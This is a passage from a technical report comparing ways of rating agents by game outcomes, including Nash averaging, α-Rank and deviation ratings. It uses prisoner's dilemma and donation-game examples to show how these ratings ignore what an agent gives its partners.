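Rating agents by their hardest partners makes sense when an agent will meet strangers who may try to exploit it, or when one serious failure would outweigh many small gains. It can also expose weaknesses that an average hides. When Balduzzi and colleagues rated 20 players on 54 Atari games, a human baseline tied for first place with the best programs. They suggest that programs had seemed better than people because the benchmark had too many games that suited programs. A test with many AI partners and few people could be skewed in the same way.

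But a hard partner isn't always informative. If the saboteur table included a partner who never moved and scored 0 with everyone, that partner would receive all the weight and both candidates would tie at 0. Marris and colleagues propose a different game between agents and tasks, meant to rate agents on tasks that are hard but solvable.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge these limits, calling Nash "a harsh master" and warning that its adversarial view may not suit every purpose. They also note that the results are only as good as the data, and that users can't choose the weights themselves, though they may have good reason to prefer different ones. For choosing a partner, this last problem seems to me the most serious, because people often know something about whom an agent will work with.

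Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, criticise Nash averaging for needing comparable scores, selecting tasks adversarially and being sensitive to which agents are in the pool. They point out that Skiing, an Atari game with large negative scores, would get all the weight if scores were not rescaled. After rescaling, the method rated eight programs on only 4 of 54 games, and four of the programs tied.

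Lanctot and colleagues found something similar with AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for LLM agents. GPT-4 came first on every task except online shopping. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on online shopping and the rest on household tasks, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo. All nine voting methods they tried ranked GPT-4 first.

In *Nash without Numbers*, Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026) address the problem of comparing scores across tasks by giving each agent one of four grades on each task, according to which quarter of the agents it falls in. With these grades, the program Rainbow was the strongest agent on the Atari data, even when the Atari games were chosen adversarially. However, grades discard the size of the differences between agents, and the resulting games between players are not always zero-sum, which can make equilibria much harder to compute.

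Nash averaging has done poorly in more recent tests. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares how quickly different methods find a good ranking when each round provides scores for only two agents on one task. It uses synthetic data, in which each of 50 tasks ranks eight agents in a noisy version of a true order, and simulated results for eight players on 57 Atari games. The table shows the average error over 10,000 rounds in identifying and ordering the top three agents, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

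| Method | Synthetic data | Atari data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.003 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Maximal lotteries | 0.019 | 0.043 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.241 |

(The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates after each result, while Elo and the two voting methods were refitted to all the data so far.)

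Lanctot and colleagues blame the adversarial choice of tasks. The Atari comparison is somewhat unfair to Nash averaging because there is no true ranking of Atari players. The researchers instead used the order that disagrees least with the rankings from the 57 individual games. That order weights every game equally, which Nash averaging is designed not to do. The synthetic data has a true order, but the comparison is still somewhat unfair because unusual tasks in that data reflect noise rather than weaknesses worth exposing.

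Maximal lotteries also use an unbeatable mix, but only of agents, and tasks are drawn with equal probability. Their error on the synthetic data was less than a sixth of Nash averaging's, so Nash averaging's error probably comes from letting an adversary choose the tasks rather than from using an equilibrium.

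## α-Rank: ratings from simulated evolution

Nash averaging needs a zero-sum payoff table for two players. Omidshafiei and colleagues designed α-Rank for games with any number of players and any payoffs, which in principle covers bargaining and teamwork. They simulate a population whose members copy one another, so that successful agents tend to spread, instead of solving for an equilibrium. An agent's score is the share of time the population spends using it. They describe the result as a forecast of which agents persist, not as advice on how a rational player should play.

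### From one mutant to a score

α-Rank models a population of m individuals (Omidshafiei and colleagues use 50) who all run the same agent, σ. One of them switches at random to another agent, τ. The model assumes that such mutations are extremely rare, so before the next one, everyone is running τ or everyone is running σ again, and the population never contains more than two different agents at once.

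While both are present, the process repeatedly picks two individuals at random, and the first may copy the second. An individual running σ copies one running τ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ)),

where Δ is τ's payoff minus σ's, and α sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. This is the same S-shaped curve that Elo uses to predict wins. If α is 0, payoffs make no difference and the probability is always one half.

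The number of individuals running τ is e^(αΔ) times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, however many there are. The mutant is therefore in the position of a gambler who starts with one chip, bets one chip at a time at fixed odds, and stops on reaching either m chips or none. The probability that τ takes over, called its fixation probability, is

ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)), or 1/m if Δ = 0.

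With equal payoffs, each of the m individuals is equally likely to have its agent take over the population, so the mutant's chance is 1/m. For m = 50 and α = 0.1, a 5-point payoff advantage raises that chance from 2% to 39%, while a 5-point disadvantage lowers it to about 1 in 100 billion.

With these probabilities, an analyst can ignore the individual copying steps and track only which agent fills the population. If there are n agents, each of the other n − 1 is equally likely to be the next mutant, so the population moves from σ to τ with probability ρ/(n − 1) per mutation. These moves form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. An agent's α-Rank score is the share of time it fills the population in the long run. This share doesn't depend on which agent filled the population at the start, because every takeover has some chance of happening.

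The three Go programs from the earlier sections, whose results form a cycle, show how this works. Taking Δ as the win rate minus the loss rate gives these scores for m = 50:

| α | Value version | Policy version | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| 10 | 36% | 32% | 31% |
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% |

At α = 1, the population stays longest with the value version, because only Zen beats it, and by a narrow margin. The population leaves Zen soonest, because the policy version always beats Zen. When α is very large, even a small advantage makes a takeover almost certain, so the population leaves each program equally fast. Nash averaging, by contrast, gives the value version most of the weight.

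### Large α and Markov-Conley chains

Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting with a small α and increasing it exponentially until the ranking stops changing. They want a large α because the outcome then depends only on which of two payoffs is higher, not on the size of the difference. At intermediate values, the units of the payoffs also matter, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling α.

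The limit is easiest to picture as a diagram with a point for each state of the population and an arrow from one state to another wherever the newcomer does at least as well as the agent it replaces. A Markov-Conley chain is a group of states in which the arrows lead from any state to any other, possibly in several steps, and no arrow leads out of the group. Rock, paper and scissors form such a chain, as do the three Go programs. An agent that beats all the others forms a chain by itself.

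A population that enters a Markov-Conley chain stays there if α is infinite. With a large but finite α, it very occasionally escapes, which lets the method compare several chains in the same game. Agents outside all the chains score close to 0.

When Omidshafiei and colleagues ranked seven variants of AlphaGo, the complete program received the whole score. The other six tied at 0, so the ranking did not order them. The score was spread more widely among 56 snapshots of AlphaZero taken while it was learning chess. The last snapshot came first with 0.39, but one taken 86.4% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of three that had trained for longer. In simulated soccer, which had many cycles, six of ten agents survived the simulated evolution.

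### One population: the margin decides

For a symmetric game between two players, Omidshafiei and colleagues use a single population. They compare what the mutant and the resident earn in a match with each other, so

Δ = M(τ,σ) − M(σ,τ).

This is the margin, the same input that Elo and Nash averaging use. What two residents earn together doesn't enter the calculation.

In the PD pool, Always Defect finishes ahead of both other agents. Those two draw with each other, so either can replace the other only by luck, with probability 1/m. The scores for m = 50 are:

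| α | Always Defect | Tit for Tat | Always Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A single defector can take over a population of Tit for Tat players because it beats its partner 14–9, even though the residents earn 30 points with one another.

All margins in the convention pool are 0, so each agent replaces the other with probability 1/m, which biologists call neutral drift. Both agents get a score of one half for every value of α. The same happens in any common-payoff game, whatever payoff the agents get together.

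### One population for each seat

The general version of α-Rank has a separate population for each seat at the table, such as the buyer's and the seller's. A state of the simulation is then a combination of agents, one per seat. When a mutant appears in one population, the other seats keep their agents, and Δ is the change in the payoff for the mutant's seat:

Δ = M(τ,partner) − M(σ,partner).

Omidshafiei and colleagues present the single population as a special case of this model. The fixation formula is the same, but Δ has a different meaning. With one population, Δ measures how far the newcomer finishes ahead of the resident. When each seat has its own population, Δ compares the newcomer's payoff with what the resident got with the same partner. The newcomer's effect on the partner's payoff still has no direct influence on Δ.

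This change protects Tit for Tat from a direct attack. If both seats use it, each earns 30, and a defector in either seat would earn only 14. Mutual cooperation still breaks down by a longer route:

1. One seat drifts from Tit for Tat to Always Cooperate. Both earn 30 with a Tit for Tat partner, so the mutant takes over with probability 1/m.
2. The other seat now has an unconditional cooperator as its partner. Always Defect earns 50 there instead of 30, and it takes over easily.
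3. The first seat now earns 0. It can switch to Always Defect and earn 10, which leads to mutual defection, or to Tit for Tat and earn 9. In the second case, the defecting seat usually goes back to cooperating, because it would earn 30 instead of 14, and the process starts again.

Mutual defection is the only state with no exit, because either seat would lose by switching alone, so it is the only Markov-Conley chain. For m = 50 and α = 0.01, the two seats spend 40% of the time in mutual defection and 31% with Tit for Tat in both seats. At α = 0.1, the figures are 96% and 3%. Raising α makes the one-point loss needed to leave mutual defection less likely, but it doesn't slow the drift from Tit for Tat to Always Cooperate.

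Separate populations also make the calculation larger. Four agents in each of four seats can form 256 combinations, and six seats would give 4,096. The time to compute the scores grows at most with the cube of this number, so it is manageable for small tables but rises steeply with the number of players. Only one seat changes at a time, which reduces the work because most transitions are impossible. With six seats, 99.5% of the entries in the transition table are 0. Omidshafiei and colleagues contrast α-Rank with Nash equilibria, which are hard to compute outside two-player zero-sum games and may not be unique.

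### The best team among the AIs

In a common-payoff game, one population per seat gives a simple formula for the scores. Let U(s) be the shared score of a combination s, and let s′ differ from s in one seat. From the fixation formula, with Δ = U(s′) − U(s), a move from s to s′ is

e^(α(m−1)Δ)

times as likely as the reverse move. The shares of time balance if, for each such pair, the population moves in both directions equally often. That requires s′ to have e^(α(m−1)Δ) times the share of s, so every combination's share must be proportional to

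e^(α(m−1)U(s)).

Higher shared scores therefore always get more time. This is a clear improvement on Elo and Nash averaging, which can't distinguish the agents in the convention pool when they work from margins. The formula gives these scores for m = 50:

| Agents in the two seats | Shared score | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 10 | 0.605 | 0.993 |
| B and B | 9 | 0.371 | 0.007 |
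| A and B | 2 | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| B and A | 2 | 0.012 | 0.000 |

At α = 0.1, a lead of one point in ten gives A a score of 0.993 against 0.007. The gap between the scores also depends on m, because α and m − 1 only appear multiplied together. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how much better A plays.

The ranking also depends on how the limit is taken. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) mentions a second method, which sets α to infinity and then perturbs the chain slightly so that the population can still escape. If the perturbation gives every losing move the same tiny probability, both matching pairs are equally hard to leave, and each mismatched pair is equally likely to lead to either of them. A–A and B–B therefore get one half each, and A's extra point no longer affects the ranking.

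With finite α, the method favours the best team that the AI agents can form among themselves. The human proxy does better with B, but it doesn't affect these scores because it isn't in either population. In the version with separate seats, an analyst can put the proxy alone in the second seat and let A and B compete for the first. B would then hold the first seat 88% of the time at α = 0.01 and almost all the time at α = 0.1.

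Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, apply α-Rank to agents that cooperate on graph colouring, a puzzle in which linked points must get different colours. They train agents with distinct styles of play, simulate matches between them and rank the combinations of styles. They aim to find strong strategies for people or programs that must work with partners whose habits formed independently. The ranking helps with this only to the extent that the trained styles resemble those partners' habits. It also rates whole combinations, so a style from the best combination may do badly with other partners, as A does.

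### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Biologists have long studied the three strategies in the PD pool, though often with a rule for success different from α-Rank's. In α-Rank with one population, an individual's success depends only on its current opponent. Omidshafiei and colleagues note that it could instead depend on the whole population, so that a Tit for Tat player also benefits from meeting other Tit for Tat players.

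Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, analysed these strategies in finite populations with mutation. Always Defect was the only strict equilibrium, meaning that a single player who switched away from it would do worse. The population still kept cycling from Always Defect to Tit for Tat, then to Always Cooperate and back to Always Defect.

The PD pool gives a similar result if each individual's payoff is its average against the other 49 members and the rest of one-population α-Rank is unchanged. A lone Tit for Tat player among defectors does slightly worse than they do. Once there are five Tit for Tat players, they do better than the defectors, because the 30 points they earn with one another outweigh what they lose to defectors. At α = 0.1, a single Tit for Tat mutant has a 7.6% chance of taking over, almost four times the chance under neutral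 drift. Both sets of scores below use m = 50 and α = 0.1.

| An individual's payoff comes from | Always Defect | Tit for Tat | Always Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its match with the other type (α-Rank) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All other members of the population | 20% | 78% | 2% |

Both rows use the same agents, payoffs and copying rule, so Tit for Tat ranks below Always Defect in the first row because of a modelling choice. The result also depends on α. At α = 1, Tit for Tat's share in the second row falls to 55%, and at higher values Always Defect leads again, because the first few Tit for Tat players are less likely to survive their initial disadvantage.

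Neutral drift ends cooperation in these cycles. A population of Tit for Tat players can resist defectors, but it cannot keep out unconditional cooperators, who earn exactly as much and are then exploited by defectors. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that such indirect invasions, in which a neutral mutant makes it possible for another mutant to invade, made up more than 80% of the transitions in simulated cycles with over 500 individuals, and up to 100% with 1,000.

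Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate tie exactly only when players make no mistakes. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) points out that a mistake can lock two Tit for Tat players into alternating cooperation and defection. Such mistakes would lower the scores on which the cooperative state depends.

### Do the chains match where evolution ends up?

Omidshafiei and colleagues justify α-Rank partly by its link to the replicator dynamic, the standard model of evolution in an infinitely large population. In that model, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. An attractor of the dynamic is a smallest set of states that draws in everything starting close enough to it. Attractors can be complicated and hard to find, while a computer can find Markov-Conley chains quickly, so it would be useful if the two matched.

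According to the survey *Preference graphs* (2025), Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that every attractor contains all the states of at least one Markov-Conley chain. They also conjectured that every attractor contains exactly one such set of states and that every such set lies in an attractor.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved this. (Papadimitriou is also one of the inventors of α-Rank.) One of their counterexamples has three players. In part of the game, each player has two options, and the arrows offer no route from the state a, where all three use their first option, to the state b, where all three use their second. Arrows change one player at a time, but in the replicator dynamic all three populations can shift together. If a share w of each population uses the second option, w changes at the rate

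w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

This is never negative. Starting near a, the populations move towards an even mix, and from just beyond it they continue to b. Any attractor that contains a must therefore also contain b, although a and b belong to different chains. α-Rank would treat the two chains as separate long-run outcomes, even though the replicator dynamic has only one attractor in this game.

The conjecture does hold for two-player zero-sum games and for potential games, in which a single function tracks what every player gains by switching strategies. Common-payoff games are potential games because the shared score is such a function, so both A–A and B–B in the convention pool are attractors as well as chains. The conjecture isn't guaranteed to hold for mixed-motive games in general, but Biggar and Papadimitriou give a condition that is quick to check and is sufficient for it to hold in any two-player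 game.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, prove that whenever the states of a chain form a simple cycle, that cycle is an attractor, whatever the sizes of the payoff differences. Their earlier paper had shown this only for cycles in two-player games where all the differences are equal. They also describe a family of three-player games, studied by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which the players can earn far more on the cycle than at the Nash equilibrium. For such games, a method that follows the cycle gives a better estimate of what the agents would earn than one that looks for an equilibrium.

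Even a matching attractor doesn't show that the scores are right, because they depend on how long the population spends in each state. In another example from the 2025 paper, one player has an option that is always worse than another. The replicator dynamic eliminates the worse option from any starting point that mixes all the options. But the arrows lead from every state to every other, so α-Rank would give that option a positive score even at very large α.

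Attractors also leave out states that can last indefinitely. In the PD pool, mutual defection is the only attractor. But if more than five ninths of each seat's population used Tit for Tat and the rest used Always Cooperate, a rare defector would earn less on average than the cooperators' 30 and die out. Cooperation would then continue under the replicator dynamic, which has no random drift. α-Rank favors defection because drift eventually carries Tit for Tat's share below five ninths.

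### Noisy scores

All of this assumes an exact score table. Rowland and colleagues calculated how many matches an analyst needs when scores are noisy. For infinite α, it is enough to know which of two payoffs is higher in each comparison that the method makes. If scores lie between −L and L, the smallest gap between two compared averages is g, and there are K players and N combinations of agents, then all comparisons are correct with probability at least 1 − δ if each combination plays more than

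8L² ln(2NK/δ) / g²

matches. The convention pool has four combinations and a smallest gap of 7 points (9 against 2). If single matches score between −20 and 20, then 377 matches per combination give 95% confidence. If the smallest gap were 1 point, the number would be about 18,500.

Close comparisons take up most of the matches, so Rowland and colleagues propose continuing only with comparisons that remain unresolved. A soccer table with ten agents still involved 900 comparisons, and the stricter versions of their procedure used all 100,000 matches allowed. Some comparisons barely affect the final ranking, so Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, instead choose the matches expected to be most informative about it.

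No procedure, including these two, is guaranteed to resolve an exact tie in a finite number of matches, so Rowland and colleagues exclude ties from their analysis. Agents that cooperate reliably will often tie, as Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate do when their partner is Tit for Tat. If noise made Tit for Tat look slightly better in that comparison, the first step from cooperation to defection would disappear at infinite α, and mutual Tit for Tat would become a second Markov-Conley chain. If noise made it look slightly worse, mutual defection would remain the only chain.

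## Ratings for games with shared interests, and what they record of a partner's gain

Applying Nash averaging to the payoffs themselves would include what two agents produce together, which margins leave out, but an agent's rating could then depend on which equilibrium the analyst uses. A player earns the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, while other games can have many equilibria with very different payoffs.

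### Why Nash averaging does not carry over

Nash averaging rates an agent by its average result against an equilibrium mix of partners. The PD pool has several such mixes, and they give different ratings:

| Equilibrium mix of partners | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect only | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Tit for Tat only | 30 | 14 | 30 |
| 5/9 Tit for Tat, 4/9 Always Cooperate | 30 | 30 | 30 |

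Always Defect ranks first under the first mix and last under the second. Nash averaging chooses the most even equilibrium, which here is the third, so all three agents tie. The tie comes from this selection rule. Any mix of Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate is an equilibrium as long as Tit for Tat makes up at least 5/9 of it. The most even of these mixes has as much Always Cooperate as that limit allows, and at the limit defecting scores as well as cooperating.

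### Payoff ratings

In *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) avoid the difficulty of computing Nash equilibria outside zero-sum games by using correlated equilibria, which let the players coordinate. Instead of each player randomising separately, as in a Nash equilibrium, a device such as a traffic light draws a choice for every player at once and shows each player only its own. No player can gain by disobeying after seeing its choice.

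A coarse correlated equilibrium demands less. Each player decides whether to follow the device before hearing anything, and the only alternative is to commit to one fixed strategy. Let σ(i,j) be the probability that the device assigns agent i to the first seat and agent j to the second. The first player has no reason to opt out if, for every agent k,

Σ σ(i,j) [M(k,j) − M(i,j)] ≤ 0, summed over all i and j.

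The same must hold for the second player. Every Nash equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium meets these conditions. The conditions are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can search all the solutions quickly.

An agent's payoff rating is its average payoff when the device assigns that agent. Marris and colleagues choose among the equilibria by finding the strictest one, in which a player loses as much as possible by making even the most attractive fixed commitment. They then relax this requirement very slightly and take the most even distribution that satisfies it. This gives every agent some chance of being assigned, which it needs to have a rating.

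In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 3 points for attending their favourite together, 2 for attending the other concert together and 0 for going alone. In the equilibrium where they randomise separately, they often end up at different concerts and average 1.2 points each. If they instead pick the concert with a shared coin flip, they always go together, and the Bach lover's payoff ratings are 3 for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky.

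The drawback is that the device may give different agents very different partners. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Driving on gets the higher payoff rating because the equilibrium always pairs it with a partner who swerves. An average over all partners ranks swerving higher because it includes the crash when both drive on.

Adding a copy of an agent can also change payoff ratings, because the most even distribution over the larger pool may divide the probability differently.

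### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues introduced deviation ratings in 2025 to solve the problem of copies. The rating of agent k is the sum in the condition above, which is a player's average gain from committing to k instead of following the device. In equilibrium nobody gains by committing, so no rating is above 0. A rating of −2 means a player who commits to the agent scores 2 points less on average than by following the device.

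Several equilibria can produce the same gains, so the method selects the gains directly and never has to settle on a single equilibrium:

1. Find the joint distributions that make the largest gain, over all players and agents, as small as possible.
2. Some agents' gains are stuck at this value. Record it as their rating and hold it fixed.
3. Repeat for the remaining agents until every agent has a rating.

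Each round solves a linear program and settles at least one agent, so the number of rounds is at most the number of agents summed over the seats.

Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings always exist and are unique. An agent that does at least as well as another with every partner never gets a lower rating. Adding a copy of an agent leaves all ratings unchanged, in games with any number of players and any payoffs. The copy gives the device more ways to divide probability, but it doesn't change which combinations of gains are possible. An agent that randomly chooses at the start to play like one of two others gets the average of their ratings, weighted by the probability of choosing each.

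In two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings match Nash averaging up to a constant, except when there are several equilibria. They also remove the exception to clone invariance in the earlier example, where A and B always draw and C loses to A by 1 and to B by 2. C's deviation rating is −2 with or without a copy of B, because the method keeps lowering C's gain until all the weight is on B.

As with Nash averaging, ties are common. Marris and colleagues applied the method to Livebench, a set of 18 tasks for LLMs. They set it up as a game between two models and a third player who picks tasks that separate them. Four models tied for first place, each strong on different tasks.

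### The PD pool under deviation ratings

The strictest equilibrium of the PD pool uses only two of the six possible pairings:

| First seat | Second seat | Probability | First player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | Tit for Tat | 21/53 ≈ 0.396 | 30 |
| Always Defect | Always Cooperate | 16/53 ≈ 0.302 | 50 |
| Always Cooperate | Always Defect | 16/53 ≈ 0.302 | 0 |

A player who follows the device averages 0.396 × 30 + 0.302 × 50 = 26.98 points. A player who commits to one agent instead meets Tit for Tat with probability 0.396 and each of the other two with probability 0.302:

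| Commit to | Average points | Deviation rating |
|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 0.396 × 14 + 0.302 × (50 + 10) = 23.66 | −3.32 |
| Tit for Tat | 0.396 × 30 + 0.302 × (30 + 9) = 23.66 | −3.32 |
| Always Cooperate | 0.396 × 30 + 0.302 × (30 + 0) = 20.94 | −6.04 |

To check that no equilibrium is stricter, take a weighted average of the gains from committing to Always Defect (weight 11/53) and to Tit for Tat (weight 42/53), and average it over the two seats. Its value depends on the pairing that the device draws:

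| Pairing | Weighted gain |
|---|---|
| Tit for Tat with Tit for Tat | −3.32 |
| Always Defect with Always Cooperate | −3.32 |
| Always Defect with Always Defect | −0.79 |
| Tit for Tat with Always Cooperate | 0.42 |
| Always Cooperate with Always Cooperate | 4.15 |
| Tit for Tat with Always Defect | 6.44 |

No pairing has a value below −3.32, so no mixture of pairings can bring both gains below that value. A mixture reaches it only if it uses just the first two pairings, in proportions that make the gains equal for both agents and both seats. Only the probabilities above do this, so they also determine the rating of Always Cooperate.

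This equilibrium is an odd standard for judging cooperation. In 60% of draws, one player exploits the other. A player who learned that it had been assigned Always Cooperate would want to switch to Always Defect and earn 10 points instead of 0, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one. Mutual Tit for Tat would give each player 30 points, more than the average of 26.98 in this equilibrium. The method does not select it because a player could then commit to Tit for Tat without losing points, whereas in the strictest equilibrium a player loses points by committing to any strategy.

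The same equilibrium gives payoff ratings of 50 for Always Defect, 30 for Tit for Tat and 0 for Always Cooperate, because the device pairs every defector with someone to exploit. Deviation ratings avoid this by comparing all agents against the same mix of partners. They also tie Tit for Tat with Always Defect for first place, whereas the margin-based measures put Always Defect there alone. Despite the tie, Tit for Tat's partners earn almost four times as much on average as Always Defect's.

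In the convention pool, the strictest equilibrium puts 7/15 of the probability on A–A and 8/15 on B–B, and both agents get a rating of −3.73. A's extra point in self-play changes the probabilities but not the ranking.

### A partner's gain cancels out

The tie between Tit for Tat and Always Defect reflects a general limit. Suppose that everyone who plays with agent j receives an extra amount g(j), whatever they do themselves. The new table is

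M′(i,j) = M(i,j) + g(j).

A player who considers committing to agent k compares two payoffs with the same partner, so the extra amount cancels:

M′(k,j) − M′(i,j) = M(k,j) + g(j) − M(i,j) − g(j) = M(k,j) − M(i,j).

Every deviation gain stays the same, so every deviation rating does too. Marris and colleagues call this property offset invariance and consider it desirable. The separate-seat version of α-Rank also has it, because Omidshafiei and colleagues too compare payoffs earned with the same partner.

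The equilibria don't change either. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) states this for Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, including approximate ones. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call this part of the payoffs "nonstrategic". To isolate it in a two-player game, they average each column of a player's payoff table. In a score table, these column averages are the numbers used in the first section to compare the agents as partners.

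Candogan and colleagues show that the nonstrategic part of a game strongly affects how good its equilibria are. In any game, changing this part alone can make the equilibria without randomisation exactly the outcomes where no player can be made better off without making another worse off. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, this can be done by subtracting 5 points from anyone whose partner cooperates. Mutual cooperation then gives each player −2, mutual defection still gives each player 1, and both get 0 if only one defects. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, but it is now the best outcome for both players.

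The same can be done to the PD pool. Take 30 points from everyone who plays with Always Cooperate, and give 30 to everyone who plays with Always Defect:

| Points earned by ↓ when playing with → | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Always Defect | 20 | 40 | 14 |
| Tit for Tat | 0 | 39 | 30 |
| Partners' average | 6.7 | 36.3 | 24.7 |

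Always Cooperate, which was the best partner, has swapped places with Always Defect, which was the worst. Someone who plays like Tit for Tat now earns 0 with Always Cooperate and 39 with Always Defect. Yet all deviation ratings and all separate-seat α-Rank scores are unchanged, so nobody can use them to tell which agent leaves its partners better off. This conclusion about choosing a partner is this report's inference from the invariance theorems, not a result from the papers that prove them.

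The scores still depend on how a partner's payoff varies with the partner's own choices, so Tit for Tat's punishment of defectors affects them. But they omit the overall level of that payoff. Common-payoff games partly avoid this problem, because an agent that raises its partner's score raises its own by the same amount.

Payoff ratings do change when the columns change, but the wrong agent gets the credit. In the altered table, the ratings are 30 for Always Cooperate, 30 for Tit for Tat and 20 for Always Defect. Always Cooperate's partners now earn 30 points less, yet it rises from last to joint first because the device pairs it with Always Defect, whose partners earn 30 points more.

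### Helping and harming

The donation game isolates the effect of helping. As *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes it, each player can give up c of its own payoff to give the other a benefit b. If b is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Holding the partner's choice fixed, helping changes the agent's own payoff by −c, its margin by −(b + c) and the joint score by b − c. The table uses c = 1 and b = 3, and adds an agent that pays the same cost to harm its partner:

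| An agent pays 1 point so that its partner | Own payoff | Margin | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gains 3 points | −1 | −4 | +2 |
| loses 3 points | −1 | +2 | −4 |

In one round of this game, an agent that never helps has a deviation rating of 0 and one that always helps has a rating of −c, regardless of the benefit b. With Nash averaging on margins, the ratings are 0 and −(b + c), so the helper's rating falls as its help becomes more valuable. If c is 1 and b rises from 3 to 30, the helper's deviation rating stays at −1, while its Nash average falls from −4 to −31.

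Margins also reward an agent for harming its partner whenever the partner loses more than the agent does. Biologists call this spite. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) models an infinite population in which individuals meet in pairs and the one with the lower payoff may switch to the other's type. Success in this model depends on the difference between the two payoffs, as in one-population α-Rank.

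One of their examples is a contest over a resource worth 1 point. Two doves share it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight and lose half a point each on average. In the standard model, where success depends on average payoff across the population, the population settles at half hawks and half doves, and both average a quarter of a point per contest. When success depends on the payoff difference within each pair, a hawk beats every dove it meets, so hawks take over and everyone loses an average of half a point per contest.

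A weaker effect appears even when individuals are not compared in pairs. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that in a finite population, evolution favours players who lower their competitors' payoffs as well as raising their own. The effect is stronger in smaller populations, where each competitor matters more. (Some biologists would call such behaviour selfish, since weakening a competitor benefits the one who does it.)

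The size of the competing group therefore determines how much margins matter. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, restates a result by Hilbe for an infinite population whose members interact and reproduce in random groups of N. Evolution then proceeds as if the score table were

M − (M + Mᵀ)/N = (1 − 1/N) M − Mᵀ/N.

With groups of two, this is half the margin, and as the groups grow, it approaches each individual's own payoff. Helping changes an individual's success by −(1 − 1/N)c − b/N. For c = 1 and b = 3, that is −2 in groups of two, −1.2 in groups of ten and close to −1 in very large groups. Larger groups shrink the penalty for benefiting a partner towards zero, but the partner's gain never raises the individual's success.

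### When partners reward help

A defender of these ratings could reply that helping raises an agent's own payoff when partners return the help, as Tit for Tat does. The score table uses total payoffs over whole matches, so the agent's score already includes any help it gets back.

Whether this is enough depends partly on how long the agents play together. Suppose that after each round of the donation game there is another with probability w. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* values a cooperative partner at b − c in each of an expected 1/(1 − w) rounds. With a Tit for Tat partner, an agent that never helps gets b once and nothing afterwards. Mutual help therefore pays more if

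(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

With c = 1, b = 3 and w = 0.8, an agent that also plays Tit for Tat earns 10 points and one that never helps earns 3.

The reply also depends on who else is in the pool. If a share q of partners play Tit for Tat and the rest never help, Tit for Tat earns more than never helping when

q > c(1 − w) / (w(b − c)).

With the same numbers, one partner in eight is enough. Partners who help everyone make it harder, because a defector can exploit them without being punished. In the PD pool, let t, d and a be the shares of partners who play Tit for Tat, Always Defect and Always Cooperate. Tit for Tat then has a higher average payoff than Always Defect only if

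16t > d + 20a.

With equal shares, the left side is 16/3 and the right side is 21/3, so Always Defect leads. Without Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat would lead as long as it made up more than 1/17 of the partners.

An agent can gain by helping a partner that never notices the help. If a cooperative partner is about to become unavailable, through injury or bankruptcy for example, saving it at a one-time cost is worthwhile when that cost is less than (b − c)/(1 − w). The agent benefits from the partnership continuing, so the partner doesn't need to know who helped.

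These arguments apply to measures based on an agent's own payoff, but not to those based on its margin over its partner. When a partner returns help, the agent gains b and the partner loses c. This raises the agent's margin by b + c, which only cancels the equal drop from helping first.

Even an agent's own payoff reflects the help it gives only if its partners help it in return. If each act of help it gave were worth 30 points to its partners instead of 3, and they behaved exactly as before, its own payoff would not change. It would also earn nothing for helping someone who could not repay it and whom it would never meet again.

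## How the choice of agents in the pool changes the ranking

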